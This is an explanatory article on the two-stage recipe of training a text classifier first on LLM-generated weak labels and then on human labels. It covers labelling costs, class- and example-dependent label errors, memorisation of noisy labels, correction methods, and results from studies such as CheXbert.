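# Training a classifier first on LLM-generated labels and then on human labels

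## What is the two-stage recipe?

A text classifier assigns each piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "hateful" and "not hateful". Developers usually train one on examples labelled by people, which are slow and expensive to collect. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, can label the same examples far more cheaply, but some of its labels will be wrong. In the two-stage recipe, developers first train a small classifier on many LLM labels, then continue training it on a small number of human labels. They hope the classifier will learn most of the task in the first stage and that the second will correct what the LLM got wrong.

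Comment moderation is a convenient example. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments on political parties' videos. They compared human labels with LLM labels and did not train on one after the other, but they recorded how they obtained each kind of label and what it cost.

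### Encoder, head and labels

This kind of classifier has an encoder, a large neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, and a head, a small final layer that turns those numbers into a probability for each class. Two of the encoders that Hakimi and colleagues used have about 110 million parameters (adjustable numbers) each. The head has 1,538 parameters, with one weight for each pairing of 768 encoder outputs with two classes, plus one offset per class.

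The encoder is already pretrained. Its developers hid words in a very large body of text and trained the network to predict them, which taught it a lot about language without labelled data. This is called self-supervised pretraining because the text itself supplies the answers. Most encoders in this field are based on the design of BERT, which Google released in 2018. To adapt an encoder to a particular task, developers add a head and fine-tune the resulting classifier. A training program compares the classifier's probabilities with the labels of some examples, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeats.

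People sometimes call the recipe's first stage "pretraining" too, which can be confusing. Hsu and Roberts (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Knowledge-free Weak Supervision*, applied the recipe to hospital notes and placed it between "the now-standard pre-training and fine-tuning steps". In ordinary pretraining, a model predicts hidden words, and the right answer is always the word the writer used. An LLM's label is a judgement on the task at hand, and researchers call it a weak label because it is cheap but has an appreciable chance of being wrong. They treat a label given by a person as the reference, and papers often call it a gold label. The LLM that produces the weak labels is called the teacher, and the classifier trained on them is called the student.

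### The procedure

The recipe starts with the labelling prompt, which tells the LLM what to decide. Hakimi and colleagues first asked ten people whether a comment was anti-immigrant and found very little agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.175, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They then split the question in two, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrays these groups negatively. A comment counts as anti-immigrant only if both answers are yes. The LLM received the human annotators' guidelines word for word, and the split improved its labels too. With 3,800 labels, students trained on the two-question answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat students trained on its single-question answers with all four encoders.

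A prompt needs checking before it labels thousands of texts. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, ran theirs on 250 human-labelled texts, read the roughly fifty cases where the LLM and the people disagreed, and clarified the prompt. In one task, GPT-4 had counted any mention of a foreign country as a mention of immigration, so they added a sentence to rule that out. They advise stopping after one or two rounds, because a prompt that fits 250 texts closely may fail on others. Human labels can also help to choose the teacher LLM. Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, tried three LLMs on 1,000 human-labelled tweets and chose Llama-3.3-70B, although its lead over the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano could easily be due to chance.

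The teacher then labels a large pool of unlabelled texts. A program has to read the answers, so the prompt fixes their form, for example a single digit or a short structured record. Some answers are still unusable. Hakimi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3.5 to label 25,974 comments. GPT-5.2 returned a readable answer for every comment, but Qwen3.5 ran past its output limit on 136, which were left out of training. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) avoided parsing answers in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, which deals with hate speech. They measured the probability that Llama-3's next word would be "1" rather than "0", averaged it over ten phrasings of the question, and kept a post only if one class reached 0.85. This filter removes doubtful labels, but it probably also removes many borderline posts, which are the ones a student most needs help with.

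The classifier's initial parameters, θ₀, consist of those of the pretrained encoder and a randomly set head. With parameters θ, the classifier gives label y the probability p(y | x; θ) for text x. The first stage starts at θ₀ and adjusts the parameters to reduce the average cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | x; θ), over the weakly labelled texts, which produces new parameters θ₁. The loss is close to zero when the classifier gives the listed label a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. The second stage starts at θ₁ and reduces the same average over the human-labelled texts to produce the finished classifier. Training on human labels alone runs the second stage from θ₀, so in principle the two methods differ only in where they start.

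The starting point matters because a few hundred human-labeled examples are too few to determine 110 million parameters. Many parameter settings fit those examples equally well, and a short training run tends to end at one near where it began. The student therefore tends to keep what it learned from the weak labels, right or wrong, unless the human labels contradict it.

Hsu and Roberts followed this sequence to train a classifier to mark phrases in hospital notes, such as drug names and dosages. They used human labels for three, five, ten or fifty notes. In the simpler of their two versions, an unmodified Llama2-13B, an open LLM from Meta, labelled the rest of the few hundred training notes. Its prompt described the task and showed eight labelled sentences. Hsu and Roberts reported gains over training on human labels alone, mainly when few notes had human labels.

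Finally, developers test the student on human labels that were not used to write the prompt or in either stage of training. Testing on the LLM's own labels would only measure how well the student imitates the LLM. Hakimi and colleagues had at least three people label each of 1,200 comments, took the majority answer, and reserved 85% of these comments for the test. These labels are imperfect, since an expert who relabelled 120 of the comments without seeing the earlier answers agreed with the majority on 88.3%. Kurniawan and colleagues dropped 103 of their 2,000 tweets because two annotators disagreed about them, which makes the labels cleaner but the test easier than real use.

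### How to score a classifier

Accuracy, the share of texts that a classifier labels correctly, is misleading when one class is rare. About 22% of the reference comments in the TikTok study were anti-immigrant, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be 78% accurate but miss every anti-immigrant comment. Researchers therefore report precision, the share of flagged texts that were flagged correctly, and recall, the share of texts that should have been flagged that the classifier did flag. In one trial by Kurniawan and colleagues, 150 of 300 tweets contained concrete information about a cyber threat. Llama-3.3-70B flagged 115 tweets, 95 of them correctly, so its precision was 95/115, or 0.83, and its recall was 95/150, or 0.63.

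F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), which here comes to 0.72. When precision and recall differ, F1 is lower than their plain average. For example, a classifier that flagged every comment in the TikTok test would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.22, so its F1 would be 0.36, while the plain average would be 0.61. Some studies report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

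All these measures depend on a threshold, the probability above which the classifier flags a text. AUC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen hateful post higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Shubeli and colleagues chose it because it stays comparable between datasets that contain different shares of hate speech. A high AUC does not guarantee a good F1, because a student can rank posts well and still flag far too many of them at its default threshold. This matters when comparing a study that reports AUC with one that reports F1.

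### Why not run the LLM on everything?

The usual reason to train a student, rather than have the teacher label every new text, is that the student needs less computing time. Hsu and Roberts found that labeling 505 hospital discharge summaries took Llama2-13B 147 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) and a BERT model nine minutes. Extrapolating linearly, they estimated that all 59,652 discharge summaries in MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records, would take the LLM 727 days on one Nvidia A100 GPU and BERT about 18 hours.

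That is a ratio of about 950 to 1, but it could differ in other setups. By their count, the LLM performs only about 76 times as many arithmetic operations per sentence, so other factors, such as how the software fed sentences to the GPU, must account for much of the gap. The length of the texts and answers also matters. In the TikTok study, Llama-3.3-70B, a model five times larger, sorted 277,902 comments by topic in 2.2 GPU-hours because the comments were short and each answer was a yes or a no. Qwen3.5 processed less than a tenth as many comments in 26 GPU-hours when it reasoned before answering, and in 2.5 when it did not.

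At large scale, the prices of hosted models also favour training a student. Pangakis and Wolken put the cost of labelling 6.2 million tweets with GPT-4 at $8,990, compared with $15 for the 1,000 tweets they needed to train a student. *LittleLearner* (2026) reports that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu, a huge collection of educational web pages, would have cost about $46 million at Gemini Flash prices, so the project labelled a subset and trained classifiers on it. Price is not a reason to train a student for a small, one-off job. GPT-5.2 labelled the 25,974 TikTok comments for $28, and anyone who needed only those labels could have stopped there. A student is worth training when new texts keep arriving, or when texts must stay on local machines with modest hardware, as is often the case with patient records.

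Human labels are the other expense. In the TikTok study, they cost $416 for 5,000 comments, or 8.3 cents each, while each GPT-5.2 label cost about 0.1 cents. In *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) had already put the cost of labeling a sentence from a film review at 11 cents for a person and as little as 0.2 cents for GPT-3.

### The alternatives

Each ingredient of the recipe can be left out, and the options that result are the ones against which researchers can judge it.

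| Option | What the student trains on | What a comparison with the recipe measures |
|---|---|---|
| LLM applied directly | There is no student | What the small model loses or gains against its teacher |
| LLM-only training | Weak labels | What the human labels add |
| Human-only training | Human labels | What the weak labels add |
| Pooled training | Weak and human labels mixed in one run | Whether the order matters |

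The most important comparison is with human-only training, since anyone who can run the second stage already has the labels for it. The comparison is fair only if both methods use the same human labels and the same encoder. Comparing LLM-only with human-only training needs more care, because the number of labels usually changes along with their source. Kurniawan and colleagues compared 11,451 weak labels with 1,497 human ones. Hakimi and colleagues first compared 3,800 labels of each kind, then ran a separate test with 24,774 weak labels.

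Many papers describe a "hybrid" of weak and human labels, which often means training on both sets pooled together. Kurniawan and colleagues train once on the combined set. Wang and colleagues also mixed the labels in one run, but let each human label count up to three times as much as a GPT-3 label. Shubeli and colleagues come closer to the two-stage recipe because they first train BERT on weak labels. However, after each new batch of human labels, they reset the model to its state before that training and fit it to the combined set, using the human label wherever a post has both. Their results therefore bear more on pooled training than on the two-stage recipe.

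### From hand-written rules to prompts

Weak labels are older than LLMs. In *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), experts write short programs, called labelling functions, instead of labelling examples. One such function looks for the word "causes" between the names of a chemical and a disease. It votes that the chemical causes the disease if the chemical comes first, votes against if the disease comes first, and abstains if the word is missing. The functions overlap and conflict, so Snorkel estimates each one's accuracy from how they agree and disagree, without any human labels, and merges their votes into a probability for each example. A classifier trained on these probabilities can also label texts that no rule covers. This approach, known as data programming, came within an average of 3.6% of the performance of large hand-labelled training sets across the test datasets, though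 people still labelled small sets for development and testing. The two-stage order also predates LLM labels. CheXbert (2020), a classifier of chest X-ray reports, trained on the output of a rule-based labeller and then on expert labels.

LLMs took over the labelling from about 2021, when Wang and colleagues trained smaller models on GPT-3's answers. Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models in the Loop*, connected this to data programming by rewriting coded rules as questions. For example, to detect spam in YouTube comments, they asked an LLM whether a comment asks the reader to do something, and counted a yes as a vote for spam and anything else as an abstention. Questions catch more cases than code but are less precise. A rule that searched for the phrase "check out" had 100% precision and 45% recall, while the same rule written as a question had 76% precision and 58% recall.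 With their best LLM, the models trained on questions did far better than those trained on code at recognising married couples in text (an F1 of 0.63 against 0.38) and slightly worse at detecting two kinds of spam. They kept Snorkel's voting step, so the answers to several questions could outweigh one bad answer. In much of the later work, researchers ask a single LLM for the label itself and train on its reply, with no other votes to outweigh a mistake.

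## What mistakes do LLM labels contain, and what do they teach a classifier?

When a single LLM supplies every weak label, the harm from its mistakes depends on which texts it mislabels as well as how many. Researchers therefore group labelling errors by what affects the chance of a mistake. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes the three usual types. Errors are completely random if every text has the same chance of a wrong label. They are class-dependent if the chance differs between classes but is the same for every text within a class, as when an LLM misses a third of hateful posts regardless of their content and hardly ever flags a harmless one. They are example-dependent if the chance varies with the text itself, as when an LLM misses hateful posts written in slang.

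LLMs make several kinds of labeling errors. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that an LLM may consistently give higher scores than people do, misclassify certain topics, or do worse on writing by particular demographic groups. The first error is close to class-dependent, and the other two are example-dependent.

### Errors that depend only on the class

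Suppose every text is either positive or negative, and let η(x) be the true chance that text x is positive. This can lie between 0 and 1 because some texts are ambiguous. Let p be the chance that the LLM labels a positive text negative, and q the chance that it labels a negative text positive. A weak label can come out positive in two ways. Either the text is positive and the LLM gets it right, with probability (1 − p)η(x), or the text is negative and the LLM gets it wrong, with probability q(1 − η(x)). Adding these gives the chance that the weak label is positive:

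η̃(x) = (1 − p − q)η(x) + q

*On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels* (2016) gives the formula in this form. A student trained on enough weak labels learns η̃, because that is all the labels contain. It classifies a text as positive when η̃(x) is above ½, which, as long as p + q is below 1, means when η(x) is above (½ − q)/(1 − p − q).

When p = q = 0.1, the formula becomes 0.8η + 0.1, which equals one half exactly when η does. The student's probabilities are closer to one half than they should be, but it makes the same decisions. When p = 0.45 and q = 0.05, the LLM misses nearly half the positives but rarely labels a negative as positive. The formula becomes 0.5η + 0.05, and the student calls a text positive only when η exceeds 0.9.

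| True chance that the text is positive | What the student learns if p = q = 0.1 | What the student learns if p = 0.45, q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.53 |

This problem is hard to detect from the LLM's accuracy. If a fifth of the texts are positive, the LLM with equal error rates is 90% accurate and the one with unequal error rates is 87% accurate. But a student trained on the second LLM's labels classifies texts as negative even when they have an 80% chance of being positive.

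Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, proved a more general result in which p and q can vary from text to text. If p + q is below 1, the best decision for a text stays the same when

(p − q) / [(2η − 1)(1 − p − q)] < 1

and it can flip when this fails. The factor 2η − 1 is close to zero for ambiguous texts, so even a small gap between p and q can flip them, while clear cases survive a larger one. When p and q are equal and below one half, the left side is zero and no decision changes.

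Label errors make training harder even when their rates are equal. Cannings and colleagues showed that with a common error rate ρ, a classifier's excess error on true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ) times its excess error on weak labels. Excess error is the error rate above that of the best possible classifier. The multiplier is 1.25 when 10% of the labels are wrong and 5 when 40% are, so a student needs to fit the weak labels more closely, usually with more data, to reach the same quality.

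This guarantee applies to a flexible student with plenty of data. In a simulation with 90% of examples in one class and 30% of labels flipped at random, Cannings and colleagues found that the error rates of two flexible methods approached the best possible rate of 7.0% as the data grew. The error rate of linear discriminant analysis, which assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of the same shape, stayed above 7.0% however much data the method had.

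With class-dependent errors, η̃ rises whenever η rises as long as p + q is below 1, so the student still ranks texts in the right order. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a gamma-ray astronomy paper, concludes that the only remaining difficulty is finding the right threshold. A small set of human labels might therefore be enough to correct such a student, by moving its threshold from 0.5 to a better value.

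### Errors tied to a kind of text

No choice of threshold corrects LLM errors that are concentrated in one kind of text. For example, GPT-4 confused foreign countries with immigration until Pangakis and Wolken fixed their prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that posts about foreign countries make up 3% of a collection and that 5% of them concern immigration. The LLM labels all of that 5% correctly but wrongly flags 90% of the rest. Then p = 0 and q = 0.9 for these posts, and the formula gives a weak-label probability of 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9, or about 0.91. The student learns that a post about a holiday in Portugal is very likely about immigration, and it may rank that post above real immigration posts that the LLM flags less often. These mistakes make up under 3% of all labels, so the LLM could still be 97% accurate overall.

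Labelling more posts does not help. With a thousand posts about foreign countries the student's estimate might be anywhere around 0.91, and with a million it would be very close to 0.91, but the right answer is 0.05. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, write the student's expected error as a sum of two parts:

expected error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

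Here P is the true distribution of labels given the text, P_S is the LLM's, and P̂ is the student's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The second part shrinks as the student sees more weak labels. The first part does not involve the student, so the LLM's errors determine where the student's learning curve levels off. Class-dependent errors also add to the first part, but a single threshold can correct the decisions they affect for every text.

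### One labelling method, two opposite error profiles

Chhetri, Dutta and Das (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky*, checked an LLM's labels on two tasks. One was to find posts in which writers disclose their own suicidal thoughts, and the other was to find disclosures of their own mental distress. They collected posts containing words about suicide or mental health from the social network Bluesky, and Meta's Llama-3-8B, a small open LLM, labelled each post 1 or 0. Two people independently labelled a sample of posts for each task and settled their disagreements by discussion.

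| | Suicidal thoughts | Mental distress |
|---|---|---|
| Posts checked | 276 | 250 |
| Positive posts that Llama flagged | 36 | 42 |
| Positive posts that Llama missed | 29 | 1 |
| Negative posts that Llama flagged | 2 | 110 |
| Negative posts that Llama passed over | 209 | 97 |
| Precision | 0.947 | 0.276 |
| Recall | 0.554 | 0.977 |

The LLM missed 29 of the 65 posts that expressed suicidal thoughts (p = 0.45) and wrongly flagged 2 of the 211 that did not (q = 0.01). A student trained on these labels would flag a post only when the true probability of suicidal thoughts is above about 0.90. For mental distress, p is 0.02 and q is 0.53. If errors depended only on the class, every post would have at least a 0.53 probability of being labeled positive by the LLM, so the student would flag every post.

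These figures probably exaggerate both shifts because of how Chhetri and colleagues drew their samples. Llama flagged 26.1% of the suicide collection but 13.8% of the checked posts, while in the mental-distress collection it flagged 48.0% overall and 60.8% of the checked posts. If the checked posts are typical of others with the same Llama label, rescaling to the full collections moves the decision points to about 0.67 for suicidal thoughts and 0.17 for mental distress. The student would still flag too few posts for suicidal thoughts and far too many for mental distress.

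The errors also depended on the text. Llama tended to miss short posts, indirect wishes for death and statements that need context. On the mental-distress task, it wrongly flagged awareness campaigns, posts about public figures, messages of support to other people, and figurative uses of words such as "depressing" and "panic". A classifier trained on these labels therefore learns to recognise the topic of mental distress rather than people describing their own.

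Scoring a student against the weak labels does not reveal these mistakes. The best student for mental distress, a small encoder called DistilRoBERTa, reached an F1 of 0.905 when Chhetri and colleagues scored it against Llama's labels, but those labels had an F1 of only 0.431 against the human ones. Llama-3-8B is far weaker than current LLMs, and a better teacher would presumably make fewer of these mistakes. The task was also hard. The two annotators, neither of whom had clinical training, agreed moderately on mental distress, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.595.

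### The same error rate with different damage

In one experiment, an LLM's labelling errors hurt a classifier more than random errors at the same rate, which suggests that the LLM's errors were not mostly random. *LlamBERT* (Csanády, Muzsai and colleagues, 2024) used IMDb, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Llama-2-70B disagreed with the reference labels on 4.61% of the training reviews. RoBERTa-large, an improved and larger relative of BERT, was trained on Llama's labels and, for comparison, on copies of the reference labels with random subsets of various sizes flipped. It coped well with the random flips. The paper plots the comparison without giving figures for the flipped versions, but training on Llama's labels lowered accuracy by 1.7 points compared with training on the reference labels.

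Some of that 4.61% may come from errors in the reference labels. Csanády and colleagues had people re-judge 100 test reviews on which the Llama-trained student disagreed with the reference label. People agreed with the student on 45 reviews and with the reference label on 33, and judged the other 22 mixed or neutral. So the reference labels of hard reviews are unreliable, and a student's correct answers can be counted as wrong. This makes the true error rate of LLM labels hard to measure on a dataset where the LLM is already nearly as accurate as the reference.

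The gap is clearer on a task with much noisier labels. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2025) trained BERT on SemEval, where the task is to name which of nine relations holds between two words in a sentence. BERT reached 65.1% accuracy when half of the correct training labels were replaced with random wrong ones. It reached only 58.6% when trained on labels from GPT-4o, which was right on 56.5% of the test sentences, and 51.6% when trained on labels from Llama-3-70B, which was right on 47.5%.

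The likely reason is how the errors spread over the classes. Random mistakes scatter over eight wrong answers, so the right answer is still the most common label for any given kind of sentence, and a student that learns the most common label learns the right one. An LLM tends to confuse related classes, so for some kinds of sentence one wrong answer becomes the most common label. When Ye and colleagues made artificial errors at the same rate of one half, but always mislabeled a given class as the same other class, BERT's score fell to 41.0%. They also found that three different LLMs confused similar pairs of classes, which suggests that a vote among LLMs would remove fewer errors than one might hope.

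However, a classifier can be more accurate than the LLM that labeled its training data when it averages over the LLM's scattered mistakes, but it still learns the ones that recur. Llama-3.1-70B labeled 52.7% of the test sentences correctly, and BERT trained on its labels reached 60.3%.

### Lower scores, unstable students and early plateaus

Lu and Smith measured the effect on four tasks: sorting IMDb reviews by sentiment, products by department, sentences from party manifestos by whether they concern the past, present or future, and tweets into hate speech, offensive language or neither. For each task, they trained RoBERTa-base on at most 5,000 texts, using either human labels or labels from two small LLMs, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion (3B) and 7 billion (7B) parameters. They also tried two ways of replacing doubtful 7B labels with human ones. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy in percent, averaged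 over five training runs.

| Training labels | Film reviews | Products | Manifestos | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 93.8 | 96.3 | 83.6 | 91.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 93.3 | 66.1 | 66.0 | 86.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 93.0 | 92.7 | 71.5 | 83.9 |
| Qwen 7B, uncertain labels replaced | 93.3 | 91.8 | 71.1 | 81.6 |
| Qwen 7B, inconsistent labels replaced | 93.5 | 95.1 | 81.6 | 89.2 |

Training on weak labels barely reduced performance on film reviews but reduced it a lot on other datasets. The larger LLM's labels produced a much better classifier for products but a worse one for tweets. Performance dropped most on rare classes. With labels from the 7B model on the manifestos, accuracy fell by 12 points and macro-F1 by 19, from 79.4 to 60.6. Lu and Smith checked the errors by hand and found that both the LLM and the classifier trained on its labels did badly on rare classes.

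Students trained on weak labels also varied more from run to run, except on film reviews. The standard deviation of accuracy on tweets was 0.23 points with human labels and 5.31 with 7B labels. Two runs can be equally accurate and still classify individual texts differently, so Lu and Smith also measured the share of test texts that got the same class in all five runs. On the manifestos, this share was 82% with human labels and 30% with 7B labels. If a classifier decides what happens to a person's post or application, retraining it on the same data could reverse the decision.

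Lu and Smith suggest that the gap between P and P_S amplifies ordinary sampling error, but they say they have not worked this out rigorously. A simpler mechanism may also contribute. Because 1 − p − q is less than 1, labelling errors compress the student's probabilities into a narrower range. This leaves more texts close to the threshold, where small differences between runs can change the predicted label.

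The third symptom is an early plateau. In Lu and Smith's experiments, students trained on weak labels stopped benefiting from additional training texts sooner. Csanády and colleagues saw the same on IMDb with a much larger teacher, and chose 10,000 weak labels as a reasonable amount for their other experiment.

The two repairs in the table performed very differently. Lu and Smith replaced the LLM's most uncertain labels, the top 5% or 25% by entropy, with human labels. Entropy is highest when the LLM spreads its probability evenly over the classes. On three of the four tasks, the replacement gave lower accuracy than leaving the weak labels unchanged. Ranking by entropy does not identify errors the LLM makes with confidence, and errors caused by misreading the task are likely to be confident.

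To find inconsistent labels, Lu and Smith asked the LLM several times with different worked examples in the prompt, and used a human label wherever the answers changed. This recovered between 57% and 84% of the accuracy lost with the 7B labels, and on tweets it cut the spread between runs from 5.31 points to 0.69. They conclude that neither repair stabilises training, but their own figures for this method contradict that. They do not report how many human labels the method used. If the LLM's answers changed on a large share of the manifestos, the student may have recovered simply because people had labelled the hard part of the data.

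### Learning the pattern before the mistakes

A large network has enough parameters to fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones, but it usually doesn't fit the wrong ones early in training. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu et al., 2020) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after randomising 40% of the labels. Early on, the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled photographs. With more training, it learned to predict the wrong labels it had been given.

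With cross-entropy loss, each example pulls on the parameters in proportion to the difference between the probability that the network gives a class and the label, which is 1 for the listed class and 0 for the others. Suppose 10 of 100 similar positive film reviews are wrongly labeled negative. An untrained student gives each class a probability of about 0.5, so each review pulls with a strength of about 0.5. The 90 correctly labeled reviews pull toward positive with a total strength of about 45, and the 10 mislabeled ones pull toward negative with a total of about 5, so the student learns that such reviews are positive.

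Once the network gives the correct labels a probability of 0.98, each of the 90 correctly labelled reviews pulls with a strength of only 0.02, or 1.8 in total. Each of the 10 mislabelled reviews pulls with a strength of 0.98, or 9.8 in total, so the wrong labels now dominate. The network has enough parameters to fit them using details peculiar to each mislabelled review, without giving up the general pattern. Liu and colleagues proved that even a simple linear classifier first learns the general pattern and then memorizes the wrong labels when the number of input features is large relative to the number of examples.

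Early stopping aims to keep a version of the student from between the phases, one that has learned the general pattern but has not yet memorised the mistakes. After each pass through the training set, developers score the student on held-out texts, and they keep the version that scored best. Liu and colleagues proposed changing the loss instead. Their method, early-learning regularisation, adds the term λ·log(1 − p·t), where p is the network's current output for an example, t is a running estimate of that example's class probabilities built from earlier outputs, and λ sets the term's strength. The product p·t measures how well p and t agree. The term maintains the influence of correctly labelled examples after the network has learned them and weakens the influence of mislabelled ones.

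Pretrained text models behave similarly. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes earlier work that found three phases in fine-tuning BERT on wrong labels, called fitting, settling and memorisation. Its own experiments trained GPT-2, an old language model about the size of BERT, on Yelp reviews with some of the labels flipped. Accuracy was 91.3% with clean labels, 90.7% with 20% of them flipped, 88.8% with 30% flipped and 75.5% with 40% flipped. In theory, flipping 40% of the labels leaves the ideal decision unchanged, but accuracy still fell in a real training run with a limited number of examples and no protection against memorising.

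Early stopping helps much less with errors tied to a kind of text. Mislabelled posts about foreign countries share an obvious feature and are all wrong in the same way, so the student learns the mistake as a general pattern in the fitting phase, along with the true ones. There is no point at which it has learned the task but not the error. Using the same LLM to label the held-out texts makes this worse, because the version that scores best is then the one that copies the LLM most closely. This probably explains a finding, also cited in the 2026 paper, that BERT withstands artificial random errors well but degrades substantially under realistic, example-dependent ones.

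### Modelling the errors

If p and q were known, a developer could recover the true probability as (η̃ − q)/(1 − p − q). With more than two classes, the error rates form a transition matrix, a table of the chance that the LLM gives each possible label to a text of each true class. Training can use this matrix to correct the loss. But using one matrix for the whole dataset assumes that errors depend only on a text's true class.

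Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, show how badly that assumption can fit. They studied networks of documents, such as research papers linked by citations. An LLM labels some of the documents, and a graph neural network, which also uses the links, classifies the rest. In one collection, GPT-3.5 correctly labeled 64.7% of the papers about databases overall, but 81.0% in one cluster of similar papers and 21.6% in another. Correcting the loss with a single matrix reduced the classifier's accuracy by 1.9 points on average.

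CANE estimates the LLM's reliability separately for each cluster and class, without human labels, by checking how many of a labelled document's neighbours, by links or by content, got the same label from the LLM. In unreliable clusters, the classifier must be more confident before it adds its own predictions to the training set, and it overrides the LLM's labels more readily. CANE beat the strongest rival in eight of ten comparisons with GPT-3.5 labels and in eight of ten with GPT-5.4-mini labels. The noise model accounts for only about 0.5 points of accuracy, nearly all of it from treating clusters separately, and the rest of the gain comes from other parts of the method. CANE also misses the errors that matter most, where the LLM makes the same mistake on a whole group of similar documents, because the neighbours agree with each other and the method takes the labels for reliable.

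Ye and colleagues also rely on neighbours. They first train BERT on the LLM's labels, flag examples that stay far from others of their assigned class during training, and look up which labels are common among similar texts. They then train a second model on these candidate labels to predict a better label from a text and its weak label. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.2 points over plain BERT, but five of the eight experiments used SemEval, where the LLMs were wrong about half the time and the gains ran from 8 to 13 points. On the other three datasets, the gains were between 1.5 and 4.1 points. On one of these, which sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics, the method still scored lower than Llama-3-70B used directly, 72.7% against 74.0%.

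In named entity recognition, where a model marks the names of people, places, drugs and so on in a text, there are more kinds of error. An LLM can miss a name, mark one that is not there, give it the wrong type or get its boundaries wrong. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, found that the mix depends heavily on the prompt. With the same LLM and the same news texts, wrong types made up 50% of the errors under one prompt and 32% under another. Under the second prompt, the most common error, at 43%, was marking a name that was not there. On all four datasets, students trained on the LLM's labels scored within about three F1 points of the LLM itself, and far below students trained on correct labels. On OntoNotes, a collection with 18 types of name, the LLM scored 66.2, the student trained on its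 labels 65.5, and the student trained on correct labels 82.0.

Merdjanovska and colleagues found that loss functions designed to resist labelling errors in general hardly improved on ordinary cross-entropy. They instead had the student skip doubtful words during training. A word is a candidate for skipping if the student's current prediction disagrees with the LLM's label, and the student's confidence determines which candidates to skip. Applying one rule to every disagreement lowered F1 from 69.6 to 64.4 on a set of biomedical abstracts, because most words are not names and the rule discarded too many good labels. Rules aimed at one type of error, such as missed names, raised F1 by 0.8 to 2.0 points depending on the dataset.

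When Merdjanovska and colleagues used the correct labels to skip every wrong label and no others, the student performed almost as well as one trained only on correct labels. Their practical rules achieve only a small part of that improvement. The best rule depends on which error is most common, and a developer needs some human labels to measure that.

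## Does the recipe beat training on human labels alone?

In most experiments that tried both, the recipe beat training on human labels alone, but the gain varied widely. With only three human-labelled hospital notes, one version of the recipe raised F1 on one task by 48 points (a point is 0.01 of F1 or one percentage point of accuracy). With 25,000 human-labelled film reviews and a strong student, the recipe raised accuracy by 0.14 points. In one comparison it did slightly worse than human-only training. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where human labels are expensive because experts have to provide them.

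### An early test on X-ray reports

Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) ran the comparison in *CheXbert* before LLM labels were common, with a rule-based program as the teacher. Their student model labels each chest X-ray report for 14 observations. For 13 of them, such as pneumonia or a fracture, the label records whether the radiologist affirms the condition, denies it, is unsure or does not mention it. The 14th label marks reports with no finding. The teacher, the CheXpert labeler, searches for listed words and applies grammatical rules to decide whether each mention is negated or uncertain.

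The labeler produced the weak labels from 190,460 reports. Two radiologists labelled another 1,000 reports, of which Smit and colleagues used 750 for training and 250 to choose the best version of the model. They tested on 687 reports from a different institution. A BERT student reached an average F1 of 0.705 with human labels only, 0.755 with weak labels only, and 0.775 with weak labels followed by human ones. The 95% confidence intervals for human-only training (0.680 to 0.725) and the recipe (0.753 to 0.795) do not overlap.

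The weak labels probably did so well on their own because they cover rare cases. By the labeler's count, radiologists were unsure about a fracture in 0.26% of the reports. A random sample of 750 reports would contain about two such cases, while the weakly labeled set contains 488.

On held-out reports, the student trained only on weak labels closely matched the rules, with an F1 of 0.977 against their output. On the test reports, which carry about 9,600 labels, it got only eight more right than the rules did, while CheXbert, the final model, got 131 more right than the rules. For example, given "interval removal of PICC lines", both the rules and the weakly trained student labelled a catheter as present, while CheXbert correctly treated it as removed. Both also marked a heart as enlarged when the radiologist had described it as slightly larger but within the normal range. The radiologists'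 labels do not account for all of these corrections, because CheXbert also had a better encoder and more training text.

The better encoder was BlueBERT, pretrained on medical abstracts and hospital notes. Smit and colleagues made the extra text by translating the 1,000 human-labelled reports into German and back. A physician who checked 100 of these paraphrases found a major change of meaning in 14, but adding the paraphrases still raised F1.

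| Student | Human-only F1 | Recipe F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.070 |
| BERT, with paraphrases | 0.729 | 0.795 | 0.066 |
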